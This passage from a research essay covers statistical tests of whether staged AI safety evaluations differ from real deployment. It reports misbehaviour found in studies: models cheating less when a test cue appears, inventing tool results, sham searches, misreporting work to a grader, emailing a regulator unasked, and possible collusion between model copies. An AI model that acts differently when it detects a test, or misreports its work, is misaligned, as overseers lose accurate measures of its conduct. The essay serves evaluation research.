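To separate the effects of the task from those of the environment, the evaluator needs three samples: real sessions, the same real tasks re-created in the evaluation software, and the staged safety scenarios. A classifier trained to distinguish the first two detects flaws in the environment, while one trained on the re-creations and the scenarios detects unusual features of the staged tasks. If only the second classifier beats chance, better tool simulation is unlikely to help, because the staged request itself stands out. The evaluator then has to rewrite the scenario or accept that the situation is rare in deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues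 found that the environment was also at fault, since their judges usually preferred the real session even when the task was the same.

Before repairing a cue, the evaluator should check whether it affects the behaviour being measured. If the cue is a file name, the evaluator can run the tested model on two versions of the evaluation, one that asks for solution.py and one that uses a name from a real project, and compare the misbehaviour rates. An 80% chance of detecting a change from 2% to 4% requires about 1,100 independent runs of each version. If the rates are close, the file name is probably a nuisance difference, and repairing it may matter less than repairing a cue that changes the model's behaviour.

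### Repairing the evaluation

Ahlqvist and colleagues published two repair techniques for Petri audits in September 2026. In *critique refinement*, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result, and a copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model chooses the more realistic of the two versions. At every turn of the audit, the main setting runs four such chains in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism, and selects one of the four results through a knockout contest.

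The other technique, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the tested model inside real coding software, as described earlier. The table gives the realism win rates. The DISH tests used 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions of them, while the critique refinement tests used 149 scenarios of all kinds.

| Tested model | All scenarios, original | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios, original | With DISH |
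|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, but the staged transcripts are still easy to identify. After critique refinement, the win rates imply a TV of at least 0.28 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.65 for GPT-5.5, without allowing for chance. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave every model its highest win rate, though for GPT-5.5 that was only 9%.

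In the coding scenarios, Opus 4.7's mean score for voicing suspicion of a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.31 with DISH alone to 0.01 with both techniques. When asked, though, the model could still usually pick out the staged transcript.

Critique refinement is expensive enough that, for similar money, Ahlqvist and colleagues could run the auditor for 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several branches of the conversation. These long audits cost 59% to 81% as much as critique refinement in measured spending, or about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much after correcting for caching. With Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. The most worrying branch contained more misbehaviour than critique refinement produced. An evaluator who mainly wants to find misbehaviour may therefore do better with longer audits,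 at least while models rarely seem to adjust their behaviour to tests.

Making the audits more realistic also made them follow their intended scenarios less closely. With GPT-5.5, a judge's score for adherence to the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's criticism, which took the scenario's purpose into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a small experiment, adherence recovered when Opus 4.8 supplied the criticism instead. Adherence fell only modestly for the other three models, and realism still improved in the scenarios where adherence barely changed.

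Repairing an evaluation may also change what it measures. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. The refined audits applied less pressure and gave the model someone to report to, so this behaviour became less common. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, because it complied with harmful requests that were hidden in routine work, though it had refused them when they were blatant. A change in score after a repair therefore can't be attributed to realism alone.

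### Retesting after a repair

Once an evaluator has used a classifier to guide repairs, the classifier's accuracy no longer fairly measures the difference between evaluation and deployment transcripts, partly because a version can score well by luck. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 versions of an evaluation, none of them an improvement, and a classifier's true accuracy is 55% on each. If each version is tested on a separate set of 500 held-out transcripts, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 51% on average. Each version has a 28% chance of showing no significant difference at the 0.05 level, so at least one of the 20 will almost certainly pass.

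Fresh transcripts solve that problem. In their long audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the most realistic branch using one set of real transcripts, then measured its win rate against other real transcripts.

Fresh transcripts do not help if the repairs removed only the cues that one classifier uses. If an evaluator keeps changing file names until a classifier based on them falls to 50% accuracy, that classifier will also score 50% on new transcripts, even if every staged user still writes in the same polished style. The evaluator therefore also needs a classifier that was not used to guide the repairs, newly trained on the repaired transcripts and preferably using different features. If a prompted judge guided the repairs, a classifier based on word counts is a good choice because it can detect phrases that recur across the rewritten messages.

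Critique refinement carries this risk because the tested model criticises the drafts, chooses between them and then judges the finished transcript. The win rate may therefore partly reflect that model's assumptions about deployment. The model also has some influence over its own audit, and Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that it could in principle collude with its copies, though they saw no sign of this. Tuning the judge alongside the simulator, as Williams and colleagues did, makes a fixed weakness in the judge harder to exploit but does not replace a judge from outside the process.

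Before starting any repairs, the evaluator should set aside real transcripts and scenario ideas for the final test, and use each reserved set only once. Retesting also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose each retest has 80% power against an edge of 0.05, and the evaluator stops at the first pass. If three rounds of repair leave the edge at 0.05, the chance of a false pass is 49%. To keep that chance at 20%, each retest needs about 93% power, which takes about 960 held-out transcripts instead of 620. Training the classifier takes the same number again, so three rounds require about 5,800 transcripts, half of them real.

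## What follows when the classifier cannot tell them apart

Suppose the logistic regression in the worked example had labelled 1,012 of the 2,000 held-out transcripts correctly instead of 1,200. That is 50.6%, short of the 1,038 correct labels needed to reject equality, so the evaluation passes. With 95% confidence, this classifier's true accuracy is below about 52.4%. The test had at least 80% power if the true accuracy was 52.8% or more. So this classifier, with this much training data, found no difference large enough for the test to detect reliably. The total variation distance (TV) could still be anything up to 1.

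### Doing less work makes a pass more likely

Evaluators usually hope for a pass, because it supports applying the evaluation's results to deployment. The ordinary test gives them an incentive to hold out fewer transcripts, which can make a pass more likely without making the evaluation more realistic. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, an evaluator who holds out 620 transcripts has a 20% chance of a pass, and one who holds out 100 has a 76% chance.

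A weak classifier also makes a pass more likely. A team that uses the first classifier it tries may miss a real difference between the transcripts and deployment traffic, and spending a month on better features and more training data can only reduce its chance of passing. An evaluator with a small budget and a deadline will therefore tend to produce passes, even if nobody cheats.

### Equivalence testing

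Drug researchers met this problem when they wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an established one. A small trial that finds no significant difference between two drugs is poor evidence that they are equally good. In *equivalence testing*, the null hypothesis is instead that the difference is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, and the researcher must collect enough data to reject it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) explains that, unlike an ordinary test, this controls the probability of wrongly declaring two things equivalent.

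The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. The researcher declares equivalence only if both differences are ruled out. A trained classifier rarely scores well below one half, so an evaluator usually needs only the upper test. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's true accuracy is 55% or more. On 2,000 held-out transcripts, the evaluator rejects this if the classifier gets at most 1,062 right, so the result of 1,012 is low enough. On 100 transcripts, the classifier would have to get 46 or fewer right, when guessing would get about 50.

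| Held-out transcripts | Ordinary test passes although true accuracy is 55% | Equivalence test succeeds when true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 620 | 20% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

Under equivalence testing, an evaluator who wants a favourable result has a reason to collect more transcripts. But equivalence testing doesn't correct for a weak classifier, because it limits only how far that classifier's accuracy could exceed chance, while total variation distance (TV) depends on the best possible classifier. A program that labels transcripts by tossing a coin has a true accuracy of exactly 50%, so on 2,000 transcripts it would show equivalence 99.7% of the time, even if TV were 1.

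Chen and Lei propose a related summary for a different problem, checking a classifier's predicted probabilities against real outcomes. They report the smallest tolerance at which their test would not reject and let the user decide whether it is small enough. They read a smaller value as a better match, but the value is a lower confidence bound on the true separation, so a poor distinguisher also makes it small. It would bound TV from above only if the distinguisher were optimal. TV would then be at most 2A − 1, where A is the AUC, so an AUC of 0.51 would cap TV at 0.02.

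#### Equivalence over many functions at once

Liu and Gandy avoid relying on one trained classifier by using a distance between distributions called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a formula that scores how similar two items are. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two items from the first distribution, plus that of two items from the second, minus twice that of one item from each. It is zero when the distributions are equal. The MMD is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a certain family. The kernel determines this family and limits how sharply its functions can vary.

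In one equivalence test, the analyst estimates the MMD from the two samples, adds an allowance for sampling error computed by repeatedly resampling the data, and declares equivalence if the total is below the margin. A second test replaces the resampling with a normal approximation. It correctly declares equivalence more often when the distributions are close, but with small margins it can wrongly declare equivalence too often, because the estimate is not approximately normal when the distributions are nearly the same. The resampling test is therefore the better choice for evaluators who want to show a very close match, despite its lower power.

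A small MMD still does not imply a small TV. Suppose every staged session asks for solution.py, every real one asks for some other file, and the sessions otherwise match. The TV is then 1, but if the kernel compares embeddings and the file name barely changes a session's embedding, the MMD is close to 0. A model that reacts to that file name is not one of the smooth functions the MMD covers well.

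The choice of margin also matters. Liu and Gandy offer a way to compute it from the data, as the smallest effect for which the test would reach a chosen power. This method is awkward for an evaluator because a smaller sample leads to a wider margin. A better starting point is the largest error in the misbehaviour rate that the evaluator could accept.

### What a whole class of classifiers can rule out

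A better argument for taking a pass seriously is that the evaluator only needs to bound the difference in how often the model misbehaves, not the difference for every possible event. As noted earlier, the model and the grader together act as a classifier of prefixes. If the evaluator knows that no function in some class separates the two samples by more than 3 percentage points, and the model-plus-grader function belongs to that class, then the misbehaviour rates differ by at most 3 points. This holds even if TV is 1. If the model samples its replies at random, the argument works for each setting of the random numbers, and therefore on average over those settings.

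Ben-David and colleagues make this precise. For a class H of yes-or-no rules, they define the *H-divergence* as twice the largest difference, over all rules in H, between the shares of the two distributions to which a rule says yes. It can never exceed twice TV, and unlike TV, it can be estimated from samples if the class is limited enough. Their measure of how limited a class is, the *VC dimension* d, is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Halving their bound gives the difference in rates. With m transcripts of each kind, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

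difference in rates ≤ D + 2√((d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m),

where D is the largest difference that any rule in the class shows on the two samples. The second term is the penalty for searching through many rules. The table gives its size for δ = 0.05.

| Class of rules | d | Penalty with 2,000 transcripts of each kind | Transcripts of each kind for a penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Longer than some cut-off" | 1 | 0.15 | 23,000 |
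| Weighted sums of nine features | 10 | 0.42 | 213,000 |
| Weighted sums of 10,000 word counts | 10,001 | 12.9 | 325 million |

Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound in the last row gives the evaluator no information at 2,000 transcripts. Tighter versions of the bound exist, but the penalty still grows roughly with √(d/m).

If a class is small enough to give a useful bound, the evaluator has little reason to think that it includes the model's behaviour. A large language model may cheat only when a test is impossible to satisfy and nobody is likely to read the code, and no weighted sum of word counts can express that condition. A class rich enough to include such behaviour is likely to include a rule for every possible labelling of a few thousand transcripts. One of those rules will label every staged transcript "evaluation" and every real one "deployment", even if both samples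 came from the same log. D is then 1, and the bound allows any difference between the rates, up to 100 percentage points.

An ordinary pass also differs from this theory in a second way. D refers to the best rule in the class, and Ben-David and colleagues note that finding it is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. In practice, people train a classifier on an easier objective and hope that it comes close to the best rule. It can fall far short, as in the earlier example of the simulator that thanked users for broken code. Logistic regression did no better than chance there, although another linear rule applied to half of the real sessions and none of the staged ones. If that rule had described when the model misbehaves, the misbehavior rates in real and staged sessions would have differed by 50 percentage points.

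A practical compromise is to write a short list of rules before anyone looks at the data. The rules might check whether the prefix contains a failing test, mentions oversight or includes credentials. With 100 fixed rules and 2,000 transcripts of each kind, the evaluator can be 95% confident that, for every rule, the true difference between the two kinds in how often the rule is met is within 0.064 of the observed difference. This bound does not cover the model's behaviour unless one of the rules describes it.

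The problem goes away if the list contains only the model-plus-grader function. The evaluator applies that function to both samples by running the model on staged and real prefixes and grading the replies, then compares the two rates without needing the classifier.

### How a pass can mislead

#### The agent can investigate its surroundings

An agent can act to find out more about its environment, whereas a classifier only reads a finished record. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 why an unwanted scrollbar appeared in a web application. While he was away from the computer, the agent opened windows in two browsers, although he had not told it to use browser automation. It also wrote a test page and a short program that listed the open windows. Willison was fixing a bug, not running an evaluation, and nothing suggests that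 the agent was checking whether its task was real. But an agent that investigated a test environment this way would learn a good deal about it.

Suppose an evaluator's sandbox answers every command in the recorded sessions exactly as a real machine would, but has no working browser. An older model that never opened a browser would produce identical records in the sandbox and in deployment, so TV would be 0 and no classifier could do better than chance. A new model that opens a browser at the start of each session would get an error in the sandbox and a window in deployment, so TV for its sessions would be 1. The bound on misbehaviour rates doesn't apply to the new model's sessions, because it covers only prefixes like those in the samples.

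The staged sessions should therefore come from the model under test. Evaluation sessions from that model are easy to produce, but deployment sessions don't exist before release. As a partial substitute, the evaluator can tell an agent to explore both the sandbox and a disposable copy of a real machine, then compare what it finds. If a command gives different results in the two, the sandbox's response to it may need repair, even if no recorded session includes that command.

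#### A rare cue can decide the result

In the November 2026 honeypot experiment described earlier, adding one line about a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The experiment used one environment, and peralice chose this line because it was the most telling of several changes in earlier tests. The line is also more explicit than most cues, so subtler cues may have smaller effects.

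By the TV bound, a cue in 1% of transcripts can change the overall misbehaviour rate by at most one percentage point, but it can change the rate within a small group by much more, and evaluators often report that rate. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 staged transcripts are honeypots, that all 20 contain peralice's line, and that the evaluation otherwise matches deployment perfectly. With 1,000 transcripts of each kind held out, even the optimal classifier would give an accuracy test only about 12% power, so the evaluation would probably pass. Yet all the evidence about cheating comes from the honeypots. The evaluator would expect to see one or two cases of cheating in the 20, instead of about seven without the line, and would report a rate about five times too low.

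Counting extreme scores would probably catch a line that always has the same wording, but it would do much worse if each scenario revealed its purpose in different words. A pass for the whole suite is also very weak evidence about a group that makes up 1% of it. An evaluator who cares about the honeypots should therefore test them separately and also run them with the suspicious wording removed.

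#### Traffic and tools change after sampling

A passed test also applies only to the period sampled. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, seasonal habits, third-party tools and changes to privacy rules among the reasons future conversations can differ from a past sample. If a product gains a connector next month and 5% of conversations use it, that change alone makes the TV between the old sample and the new traffic at least 0.05.

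Forecast errors can be large. The forecast rate of GPT-5.4's sham browser searches, called *calculator hacking*, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast was also in the wrong direction, a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 when the rate actually rose. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment, not the older prompts. The team suspects the main cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from the live system and which they have since changed. Errors from these two sources can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a good forecast does not prove that both are small.

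This forecast, which was 21 times too low, used ChatGPT conversations, while the 49.5% realism win rate came from simulated Codex sessions. The two results therefore don't show a single sample passing a realism test and then producing a bad forecast, though such a case is easy to imagine. If the extra 33.5 cases per 100,000 turns were the only difference between simulated and real transcripts, an accuracy test would need about 55 million held-out transcripts to detect it reliably, even with the optimal classifier.

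The same simulation was very accurate for another behaviour, misstating or inventing tool results. The rate rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4, and the forecast was 198.2. A single judgement of how realistic the transcripts looked could not have been grounds for trusting this forecast and distrusting the one for calculator hacking.

### Checking the behaviour directly

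The most direct way to find out whether misbehaviour is about as common in deployment as in the evaluation is to grade transcripts from both. Equivalence testing works well here because it compares simple rates and doesn't need an optimal classifier. If the true rate is 2% in both settings, the evaluator needs about 2,400 independent graded transcripts from each to show, with 80% power, that the deployment rate is at most one percentage point higher. Without further assumptions, no number of transcripts would let the evaluator reach the same conclusion by showing that the total variation distance is below 0.01.

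Rare behaviour requires more graded turns. To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 turns, the evaluator needs about 30,000 graded turns with no cases. An accuracy test would still need far more turns to detect a difference of that size.

Williams and colleagues built such a check into their method. After a release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic to see whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether they predicted each rise or fall correctly, and how close the predicted rates were. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts were more accurate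 in 8. In the Codex sample that reached parity, GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates when it regenerated its own sessions were similar to those in real internal traffic, which supports that simulation better than the 11 of 20 result does.

Direct checks depend on the graders' accuracy. When peralice looked at the few Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of the labels against the model's actions, including labels on transcripts that the grader marked as harmless.

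The larger difficulty is that there are no real replies to grade before release. The evaluator can regenerate replies to real prefixes, as OpenAI did, or release the model to a small group of users first. In either case, the evaluator should also vary whether the model believes it is being tested. cheema notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. An evaluator can measure whether it does so by running the same tasks with and without cues that suggest a test.

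#### When nobody has labelled the deployment data

Sometimes deployment transcripts exist but grading them would take too long. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, address this problem for ordinary classifiers, such as a program that labels satellite images by land use. They want to know whether the program is less accurate on a new user's images, for which nobody has the right answers. The filter works in four steps:

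1. On a set of labelled examples, train a second, simpler model to predict whether the program's answer is correct. Its inputs are signals such as how confident the program is and how close its second choice came.
2. Apply this second model to the labelled test set and to the user's unlabelled data.
3. Average the predicted probabilities in each set to estimate the program's accuracy there.
4. Test whether the estimated accuracy on the user's data is lower by more than a margin fixed in advance.

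The filter returns "suitable" only if the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which may mean that the program does badly on the new data or that there is too little data to tell. People would be less likely to misread a two-sample test if its software used the same two words.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with the margin set to zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was at least 3 percentage points lower on the user's data, and the filter never returned "suitable". When accuracy was up to 3 points higher, the filter sometimes returned "inconclusive". When it was more than 6 points higher, the filter always returned "suitable".

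A safety evaluator could adapt the method to predict misbehaviour instead of errors. The second model would learn from graded evaluation transcripts and estimate the misbehaviour rate in ungraded deployment traffic. This works only if the signals it uses are related to misbehaviour in the same way in both settings. If the evaluated model hides its misbehaviour better when it thinks nobody is watching, the second model will underestimate the deployment rate, and the filter could label the most misleading evaluations "suitable".

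Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that without assumptions about how the two settings differ, nobody can guarantee that the estimates carry over. They propose labeling a small sample of the user's data and using it to correct the margin. If the estimated accuracy is right on the test set but 6 points too high on the user's data, a margin of 5 points becomes 5 − 6 = −1. The user's data then pass the filter only with evidence that the estimated accuracy is at least one point higher there than on the test set. For a safety evaluation, this means grading some real transcripts, though perhaps a few hundred instead of several thousand.

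The method also assumes that the inputs change while the correct answer to each input stays the same, and that both parties supply representative data in good faith. It concerns average accuracy, which a behaviour that occurs 35 times in 100,000 turns would hardly affect. Pouget and colleagues say that it does not cover safety-critical uses in which every case matters.

### How to report a pass

OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic is a good model for reporting that a test found nothing, because readers can see how common a behaviour could be without the audit finding it. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were no more than ten new kinds, and that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. From this they calculated that the audit would, with 95% confidence, have found every kind with a rate above 2.86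 per 100,000. Readers can also dispute the assumption about the audit's sensitivity.

A report on a two-sample test should give the same information: which transcripts the evaluator compared and from when, which classifier, what accuracy, what the test could have detected, and what it missed when the evaluator planted differences on purpose. With the invented figures used in this section and in the earlier example of planted cues, it might read:

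On 2,000 held-out prefixes, half from new staged scenarios and half from separate users in March 2026, a logistic regression on word counts was 50.6% accurate, which is too close to 50% to reject equality of the two distributions at the 0.05 level. The test had an 80% chance of rejecting equality if the classifier's true accuracy was 52.8%. It detected a planted file name reliably only when the name appeared in at least 11% of transcripts, and it never detected swapped tool results. The result does not limit how much the two distributions, or their misbehaviour rates, could differ.

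The evaluator should also report how many classifiers they tried and whether they chose this one before seeing the test set. If they also graded real replies, they should report those rates in the next sentence, with their margin and confidence interval. "Indistinguishable from real use" is too strong for a heading or summary, because readers will take it to cover every classifier, including the model under test. The result does support "not distinguished by a word-count classifier", which is only a few words longer.
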